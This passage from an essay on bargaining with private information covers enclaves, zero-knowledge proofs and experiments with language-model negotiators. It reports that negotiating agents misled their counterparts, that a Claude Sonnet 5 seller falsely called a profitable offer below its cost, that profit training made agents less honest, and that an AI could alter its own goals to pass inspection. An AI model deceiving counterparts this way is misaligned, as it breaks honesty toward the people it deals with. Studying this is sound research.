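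But this protocol protects only the seller's rule. The buyer has to state her value, and the seller learns it even if they don't trade. Hiding the rule also doesn't lead to any more trades, because the buyer has the same choices as under a public rule. A seller with cost 0, facing buyers who value the good at either 10 or 2, would still charge 10 and lose the sale to those who value it at 2.

The proof also concerns only the seller's price, not his cost. A seller whose cost is 0 can commit to a price of 9 as easily as one whose cost is 8. To prove his cost, he needs outside evidence, such as an invoice digitally signed by his supplier. He could then prove in zero knowledge that some supplier on an agreed list signed an invoice for 8, without revealing which one. This would solve the problem of the invoice also naming his supplier, as long as the buyer trusts the suppliers on the list not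 to sign false invoices.

### A true proof of a false limit

An agent's code can show what limit its owner gave it, but not what the deal is worth to the owner. Suppose a seller whose cost is 0 gives his agent a limit of 8. The agent can then correctly prove that its limit is 8, that it will refuse any lower price, and that it will trade at the halfway price with a matching agent. But the owner lied when he entered the number, and inspecting the agent cannot reveal the lie. The theorem on conditional disclosure avoids this problem by assuming that whatever a player discloses is true.

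If nobody can check the limits that owners load into their agents, the 1983 argument applies again. Under the revelation principle, instructing an agent counts as one more step in the bargaining, so loading a limit is the same as making an unproved claim to a mediator. Whatever trading rule the agents use, the traders in the running example can then jointly gain at most 10/3 on average, instead of 3.5.

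The problem is much smaller if one side can prove its figure. Suppose the seller must prove his true cost, and both agents are bound to a price of 1 if the cost is 0 and 9 if it is 8. The buyer then only decides whether to buy, and can't change the price by lying. Every worthwhile sale takes place, every type gains, and the average joint gain is the full 3.5, although the buyer has proved nothing. The same reasoning applies to continuous ranges, where pricing at the seller's proven cost is always efficient but gives the buyer the whole gain. False limits therefore cause losses when neither side can prove what the deal is worth to it.

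Whether a bargainer can prove a secret depends on what kind it is. Inspectors can count an army's weapons, and a supplier can sign an invoice. But what an object is worth to a buyer may depend on her plans or tastes, for which there is no document to sign. An AI system that bargained for itself might have preferences that others could read in its parameters. However, if it could change its own goals before the talks began, it could make a false claim about its limit true. For example, a seller that made itself value the object at 8 would pass any inspection of that claim.

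Better alignment between an agent and its owner would not help here, because an agent that enforces a false limit is doing what its owner wants. In their 2022 series of posts, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni ask, as a separate question, whether aligning AI systems with their overseers' intentions is sufficient or necessary to reduce conflict between those systems.

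### An inventor who must show the idea to sell it

Sometimes the secret is the thing for sale. Kenneth Arrow observed that a buyer of information wants to inspect it before paying, but once she has inspected it she has it and no longer needs to pay (*Arrow's disclosure paradox*). Patents make the idea public, and a confidentiality agreement is hard to enforce because the inventor would have to monitor every use of the idea. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1,600 start-ups which found that many never form a relationship with an investor, possibly because their founders fear imitation.

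The model has an inventor and an investor. The inventor's idea has a value w between 0 and 1. Only the inventor knows w, and the investor considers all values equally likely. The investor can realize the full value, while the inventor working alone can realize only αw. Both know α. The inventor can disclose any part of the idea, and the investor can then pay for that part or simply take it. Taking it is always more profitable, so the inventor discloses nothing and keeps αw, and the investor gets nothing.

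Stephenson and colleagues propose that both sides send agents into a *secure enclave*, hardware that runs a program so that outsiders can neither read its data nor alter it. The enclave can issue an *attestation*, a proof of which program it is running. Bargaining proceeds as follows:

1. The inventor gives the idea to one agent, and the investor gives the other a budget.
2. Inside the enclave, the inventor's agent shows the idea to the investor's agent.
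3. The agents bargain over a price, and each then accepts or leaves.
4. If both accept, the enclave sends the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise, it deletes everything.

Attestation identifies the code that controls the exchange. Because the enclave carries out the exchange, there is no original agent outside it that could behave differently from the copy inside.

The agents split the gain equally by choosing the price P that maximizes

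(P − αw)(w − P).

The first factor is what the inventor gains compared with working alone, and the second is what the investor gains. The product is largest when the two are equal, which gives

P = (1 + α)w/2.

Suppose w is 0.5 and α is 0.4. The inventor would earn 0.2 alone, so a deal creates a gain of 0.3. Each side gets half, so the price is 0.35, or 70 per cent of the value.

| | Inventor | Investor |
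|---|---|---|
| The inventor keeps the idea | 0.2 | 0 |
| The inventor discloses it and the investor takes it | 0 | 0.5 |
| The agents trade in the enclave | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Stephenson and colleagues explain in an appendix that zero-knowledge proofs would be less useful here than for a price. An investor might ask for proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel, assume it is a forklift, and find that she has bought an elephant. She can't ask about every property that matters without knowing what the thing is. Proving a property can also give away a valuable secret. During the Second World War, confirmation that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes even without details.

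The enclave works so well in this model partly because only the inventor has a secret, and revealing the idea to the investor's agent proves its value. Both agents then know the whole gain from a deal. A deal is also always worthwhile, since the investor can do more with the idea than the inventor can. The result therefore does not show that enclaves solve the two-sided problem of 1983.

An inventor could still give a false limit if α were private. Inspecting the idea reveals w but not what the inventor could earn without the investor, so inspection would not expose the lie. For example, an inventor with an α of 0.4 could claim 0.8 and raise the price of the same idea from 0.35 to 0.45.

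The investor can mislead too, by giving its agent a low budget. Suppose α is 0.4 and the inventor's agent accepts any payment that beats working alone. With a budget of 0.7, which covers the agreed 70 per cent share of even the best idea, the investor gains 0.15 on average. With a budget of 0.4, the investor's agent pays the agreed share for ideas worth up to about 0.57 and only 0.4 for better ones. The inventors of the better ideas still accept, because none could earn more than 0.4 alone, and the investor's average gain rises to 0.21.

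Stephenson and colleagues recognize that a low budget can act as a commitment, and suggest that the inventor could respond by selling only part of the idea. For example, if the whole idea is worth 1, the inventor might sell a part worth 0.57 for 0.4, leaving the investor with a gain of 0.17 instead of 0.6. This works only for ideas that can be divided. They also suggest letting both sides inspect the budget beforehand, but that would show how much money the investor loaded, not how much she would have been willing to pay.

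### What deletion protects

The enclave prevents theft because the investor's agent forgets the idea if there is no deal. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, study such forgetting in general and argue that bargainers would share more if they knew the other side could use the information only once. In their version of the war problem, two countries' generals inspect each other's bases and negotiate, but neither can remember the details well enough to plan an attack. A program in an enclave might be able to forget in this way, though human generals can't.

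An agent can benefit from forgetting because others then trust it more. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) gives an example in which a program that can't tell whether a free trial is over behaves well throughout. If it could tell, it would cheat as soon as it had been paid, so the customer would never start the trial. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) makes a similar point, that candidates might reveal an illness to an AI system only if it deletes what it learns about the ones it rejects.

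But forgetting does not always increase the total gain. Schlegel and Sun describe a shop that meets the same customer on two days. The customer's value is the same each day and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the shop remembers who bought, it charges 0.3 on the first day and doubles the price for those customers on the second. Customers foresee this, so only those with a value of at least 0.6 buy on the first day, and the shop earns 0.45 on average. If the shop forgets who bought, it charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5. Assuming the goods cost the shop nothing, the average total gain nevertheless falls from 0.775 to 0.75, because customers with values between 0.3 and 0.5 no longer buy at all.

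### How valuable a secret can be

Schlegel and Sun list attacks that recover an enclave's secrets from the timing of the processor's cache, the instructions it runs in advance, and patterns in its use of memory. Stephenson and colleagues therefore divide the secret among enclaves from several providers, so that at least k of them must collude to reconstruct it.

The providers will not collude if they expect to lose by it. Let p be the chance that someone detects a breach by any one provider, and C the penalty that each colluder pays if the group is caught. If detections are independent, the chance of catching a group of k is

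D = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Each member expects to gain (1 − D)w/k, where w is now the secret's value in dollars, and to lose DC. Collusion doesn't pay as long as (1 − D)w/k ≤ DC, which means

w ≤ kC × D/(1 − D) = kC[(1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1].

Stephenson and colleagues give the same limit but start from a different inequality, which uses pᵏ as the chance of detection. That is the chance that all k breaches are detected, and it falls as the group grows. With their suggested values of 0.005 for p and $7.5 billion for C, if three providers must collude, the limit derived here is $341 million, while their inequality would give about $2,800.

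Their own estimate is about $1 billion because they also assume that larger conspiracies are easier to spot, so they replace the exponent k in D with k². The table applies both assumptions to different numbers of providers.

| Providers that must collude | Limit with independent detection | Limit if larger groups are easier to spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $38 million | $38 million |
| 3 | $341 million | $1.04 billion |
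| 5 | $952 million | $5.0 billion |

These figures depend on the values chosen for p and C. Stephenson and colleagues give no measurement of p and describe their assumptions as somewhat ad hoc. They obtain C by assuming that the market for these services will bring in $15 billion a year at a 25 per cent profit, that five providers will share it equally, and that a provider caught cheating will lose all its future profits from that market. If it lost only half of them, the limits would halve. Stephenson and Sun work for Pantera Capital, an investment firm, and Miller works for Teleport and Flashbots, which are active in this technology, so some of the authors may have an interest in its adoption.

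The limit also has to cover everything the same group could steal at once. A thousand ideas worth $1 million each would together reach $1 billion. The calculation deters only providers with a business to lose, not an outside attacker.

If an idea is worth more than the limit, the inventor can disclose only the part the enclaves can protect. In the model's units, suppose the idea is worth 0.5 and the limit is 0.3, with α still at 0.4. The inventor sells the protected part for 0.21 and earns 0.08 from the rest. The total of 0.29 is less than the 0.35 from full disclosure but more than the 0.2 from working alone.

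### When the agents make mistakes

Stephenson and colleagues also consider an investor's agent that tries to pay the agreed price but makes a random error, equally likely to be positive or negative. The inventor's agent rejects any underpayment, however small, so half of all deals fail. The budget limits the damage from overpayments.

They conclude that the arrangement is robust to quite large errors. That depends on how the two sides divide the value. Writing θ for the inventor's share, (1 + α)/2, and allowing errors of up to 2θ in either direction, they find that the investor's average gain is

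(6 − 11θ)/24.

With an α of 0.4, θ is 0.7 and the investor loses 0.07 on average, so she does better by staying out. She gains on average only if θ is below 6/11. Under an equal split, this means the inventor could realize less than about 9 per cent of the idea's value alone.

Errors of up to 2θ are extreme, since they can be twice the highest price. When α is 0.4, the investor in the same model gains on average as long as errors stay below about 0.36. But even tiny errors cut her gain from 0.15 to about 0.075, because half the deals still fail.

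If errors are small, the investor can avoid most of this loss by telling her agent to aim slightly above the agreed price. With errors of up to 0.01, aiming 0.01 above it makes every payment acceptable and leaves her with at least 0.14 on average. With errors as large as 2θ, adding a small margin helps her only if the inventor's share is below one half, which never happens when the gain is split equally.

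## 2026: language-model negotiators deciding whether to disclose

An enclave that deletes an idea when talks fail helps an inventor only if the inventor's agent trusts the enclave enough to reveal the idea. In the theorem on conditional disclosure, a device can always determine whether the other side has met its condition. A language model has to infer this from the text it receives, and whoever runs the model can put anything in that text.

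In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how ten language models decide whether to disclose. Each model acted for an inventor in an *NDAI zone*, the kind of enclave that Stephenson and colleagues proposed for selling ideas. In the model's instructions, Bottazzi and Park explained Arrow's paradox and how the enclave solves it, warned that real enclaves are not perfectly secure, and told the model to weigh progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak. A buyer's agent then asked for the full technical details, and the model wrote a single reply.

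Bottazzi and Park varied the evidence of security in four ways:

- **No enclave.** They told the model that it was not in an enclave and that its messages might leak.
- **Claim only.** They told the model that it was in an enclave but gave it no way to check.
- **Check passes.** They made the same claim and required the model to call a verification tool, which returned a valid attestation.
- **Check fails.** They gave the model the same instructions, but the tool returned a failed attestation.

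The experiment used ten inventions and repeated each case five times, for a total of 2,000 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the ten sellers, compared each reply with a list of the invention's secret details and scored it from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed). A score of 0.3 means the reply described the approach only vaguely, and 0.5 means it contained about half the key details.

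| Model | No enclave | Claim only | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
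| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| Mean | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

The bare claim raised average disclosure by almost half, although anyone could have typed it. A passing attestation added only 0.023 to that average, because seven models disclosed more than they did with the claim alone and three disclosed less. A failed attestation reduced disclosure in all ten models. Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can reliably detect danger but can't reliably verify safety.

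The models may be better at using an attestation than this suggests. The last two conditions had identical instructions and differed only in the result of the check, and every model disclosed more when the check passed. The claim-only condition had no tool, so the tool's presence may have changed how some models replied. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0 in at least half of their runs with a passing check. A reply that only reported the result and put off the negotiation would get that score even if the model trusted the enclave.

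Not every model was cautious enough when disclosure was risky. GPT-5.2 disclosed more than half the details when told that its messages might leak, and 43.7% of them even after a failed check. In the NDAI model, an inventor without protection should disclose nothing.

### What the scores can't show

None of the models ran in a real enclave, and Bottazzi and Park wrote the attestations themselves, so the models that doubted a passing check were right. They chose this set-up to save time and money. A real enclave would also have hidden the replies that Bottazzi and Park needed to score.

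They also treat disclosure as a sign of trust, which it need not be. In the earlier example of an idea worth 0.5, the inventor gets 0.2 by keeping it, 0.35 by disclosing it in a secure enclave and nothing if the investor steals it. If the enclave is secure with probability q, disclosure pays when

0.35q ≥ 0.2,

which means that q must be at least 0.57. If the inventor could earn only 0.05 alone, the price would be 0.275 and a q of 0.18 would be enough. Two models that trust the enclave equally could therefore disclose different amounts because they make different guesses about the inventor's alternatives. A model may also hold details back in its first reply and plan to reveal them later, and the experiment stopped after one reply. Bottazzi and Park acknowledge that the link between disclosure and trust may be more complicated than they assume.

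Bottazzi and Park turned to this experiment after a disappointing trial with Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. The players' secrets are their planned moves. The researchers expected more alliances if players could negotiate in an NDAI zone, because a failed negotiation would reveal nothing. Instead, the language models formed fewer and weaker alliances than in ordinary talks, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly.

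Bottazzi and Park suspect the models did not recognize that their talks were protected. They give no figures for this comparison and did not test the explanation. Another possibility is that deleting failed talks left players with less evidence about whom to trust.

Developers have since replaced several of the models in the table. OpenAI now has GPT-6 models, Anthropic has Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI has Grok 4.7. These newer models appear in an experiment on bargaining but not yet in one on attestation.

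### Disclosure that the agents did not choose

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after disclosure by controlling what each agent knew. They tested ten models: GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7. In one of their games, two copies of a model bargain over a single item. Each knows its own cost or value, and knows that both figures come from a uniform distribution between 20 and 100.

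The agents take turns, with a limit of two, four or six messages. The last message can only accept or reject, so with a limit of two the first agent names a price and the other takes it or leaves it. Before the talks, Erdogan and colleagues gave the agents one of the following:

- no information about the other side;
- confirmation that some price would benefit both;
- both exact figures;
- both exact figures for one agent and nothing for the other, who did not know about the disclosure.

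The experiment used 15 pairs of buyer values and seller costs. Each side started once with each pair, giving 30 negotiations per model for each condition and message limit. The buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost in every pair, so any agreement produced the whole gain available and failing to agree lost it.

In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a value of 26.6. Neither knew the other's figure. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25, then 26. Each time the seller replied that the offer was below its cost, although its private notes on the second offer recorded a profit of 2.6. It rejected the final offer too, so the two lost a joint gain of 4.2. Exaggerating a cost can be a sensible tactic, but rejecting a profitable final offer was a mistake.

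Claude Sonnet 5 also made the opposite mistake of trying to accept prices that would have lost it money. When two copies of it bargained without information about each other, one of them did this in 8 of 90 negotiations. It happened in 5 of 90 when the agents knew that a profitable price existed, and never when they knew both figures. The rules of the game blocked these trades.

### More deals, but less even ones

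Agents sometimes failed to reach a deal even after confirmation that a profitable price existed. With four messages, GPT-5.1 agents agreed in 70 per cent of negotiations when they had only this confirmation and in 93 per cent when they had both exact figures. For Grok 4.7, with six messages, the agreement rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent. Each percentage is based on only 30 negotiations.

The division of the gain became much less equal. Erdogan and colleagues score a price p by

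4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)²,

where v is the buyer's value and c the seller's cost. An even split scores 1, and a price that gives one side everything scores 0. Among completed deals, the average score fell from 0.84 to 0.24 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.89 to 0.17 for Grok 4.7. A split of about 96 to 4 would score 0.17.

Most of the gain went to whoever moved first:

| Model and message limit | Information | Seller's share when starting | Seller's share when responding |
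|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, two messages | A profitable price exists | 68.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.1, two messages | Both exact figures | 97.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1, six messages | Both exact figures | 74.5% | 32.6% |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | Both exact figures | 98.7% | 17.4% |

The two-message game has the same structure as the trade example in which the seller names the price. In that example, a buyer who proved a value of 2 gained nothing. In the two-message game, a GPT-5.1 buyer gets less than 3 per cent of the gain when the seller moves first and knows the buyer's value. If that buyer could choose whether to disclose its value, it would have almost no reason to do so.

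Other models divided the gain more evenly when they had time to make counteroffers. When both sides knew both figures, Claude Opus 5.5's deals scored an average of 0.24 with two messages and 0.92 with six, while GPT-6 Sol's averaged 0.06 and 0.83. If failed negotiations count as 0, exact information raised the average score of seven of the ten models at six messages and lowered it for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7. An owner might therefore safely disclose to some models in a long negotiation, but would be relying on those models to keep behaving this way.

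The agents could not refuse to disclose, demand proof in return or bind each other to a price rule. These results therefore show what can go wrong when agents disclose before bargaining, but not whether language models could carry out conditional disclosure.

A different test by Erdogan and colleagues comes closer. Two agents exchanged two kinds of goods, either by negotiating directly or by voting on a proposal from a mediator, a third copy of the model instructed to maximize their total gain. When the mediator knew both agents' exact values, the four models tested came close to the largest possible total. When the agents negotiated directly, they did better if each knew only which good the other preferred than if they knew each other's exact values. Exact values were therefore most useful to a mediator instructed to use them for both sides. But the mediator also changed how the agents communicated,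 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who received the information.

In a sealed-bid market with three buyers and three sellers, revealing the buyers' exact values and the sellers' exact costs to everyone reduced the total gain. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6 per cent of the possible gain when they knew only how the values and costs ranked, but 64.1 per cent when they knew the exact figures. Sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so offers often fell below asking prices. Nine of the ten models did worse with exact figures.

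### When the informed side does worse

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found that telling one side the other's limit can help the side whose limit is revealed. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B in negotiations over ten everyday goods. The buyer and seller exchanged messages and simultaneous offers for up to six rounds, and traded at the midpoint of their offers as soon as the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's. Depending on the test, both, one or neither knew the other's limit.

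The agents agreed in at least 97.5 per cent of trials in every condition. This is consistent with the 1983 theorem because the ranges of limits did not overlap. For a kilogram of rice, for example, the seller's limit was always at most $2.10 and the buyer's was always at least that much.

The division of the gain is more surprising. Compared with trials in which neither side knew the other's limit, the buyer's share was 15 to 18 percentage points higher when the seller knew the buyer's limit, and the seller's share was 5 to 21 points higher when the buyer knew the seller's. In theory, the informed side should have taken more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that informed agents made concessions towards the uninformed side's ambitious opening demands.

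They did so despite trying to mislead. A judge model rated agents from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete helpfulness. Agents who knew both limits averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The other side could not verify any of the agents' claims.

An owner can't assume that informed agents will remain this ineffective. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to maximize profit, the agents became better at bargaining and less honest. Training both sides together led to aggressive outcomes that favoured the seller, and to a lower total gain than untrained agents achieved.

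### Models that read each other's programs

A seller's agent must also read the buyer's program and determine whether it meets the condition for disclosure. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested a simpler version of this skill in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They showed language models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the programs' class names were hidden, and 84 per cent when meaningless strings replaced nearly all names in the code.

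This is still far from checking a condition for disclosure. The copy-matching program would count as uncooperative in this test, because it defects against everything except a copy of itself. A buyer's program could also pass a test against one opponent and cheat another. The models made more errors on programs that use random numbers, and the program for conditional disclosure uses them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had Kimi K2 write programs for two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid. Each program received the opponent's code as input. Before writing a new version, the model could study the opponent's previous program and the results so far. Some agents were told to maximize their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

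The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The programs relied on reading the other side's code mostly in the first round, and afterwards responded mainly to past play. A single negotiation has no past play to respond to. The agents also had no private values to prove in either game.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), o4-mini read one agent's program and wrote the best reply it could for the other, alternating between the two. The agents quickly found the best joint outcome in three simple coordination games, but their results were unstable in a cooperative food-gathering task. They shared the rewards and could see the whole situation, so they had neither private values nor a reason to cheat. The finished programs did not read each other's code themselves, so they could not respond if the other side changed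 it, which a program for conditional disclosure must be able to do.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* argues that revealing source code may be impractical and presents an approach that doesn't require it. Each agent proposes its own next action, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. The proposals become binding only if everyone commits. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while agents trained without commitments learned to defect. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, groups of up to ten agents accepted more than 99 per cent of joint proposals.

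These agents had no private values either, since all of them saw the same state of the game. They also committed to particular actions rather than to a rule. A seller could propose to deliver at a price of 5, but could not propose to charge the halfway price for whatever value the buyer later proved. The paper trains agents with what it calls incentive-compatible constraints, but these only encourage proposals that leave nobody worse off and do not address honesty about one's type.

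### The missing experiment

The agents in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) have private values and must infer from offers and messages whether any price would suit both sides. But a limited search of papers posted since June 2025 found no experiment in which language models read each other's programs and reveal a reservation price only if the other program meets a condition.

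The used-car example would be a better first test than the running example, because the theory predicts no sales without proof, while conditional disclosure allows every sale. In the running example, conditional disclosure adds only 1/6 to the best possible average gain, and ordinary bargaining mistakes could easily hide that difference. Since language models sometimes accept bad deals, the experiment would also need a control group that bargains without proof, to show how many of the sales were mistakes.
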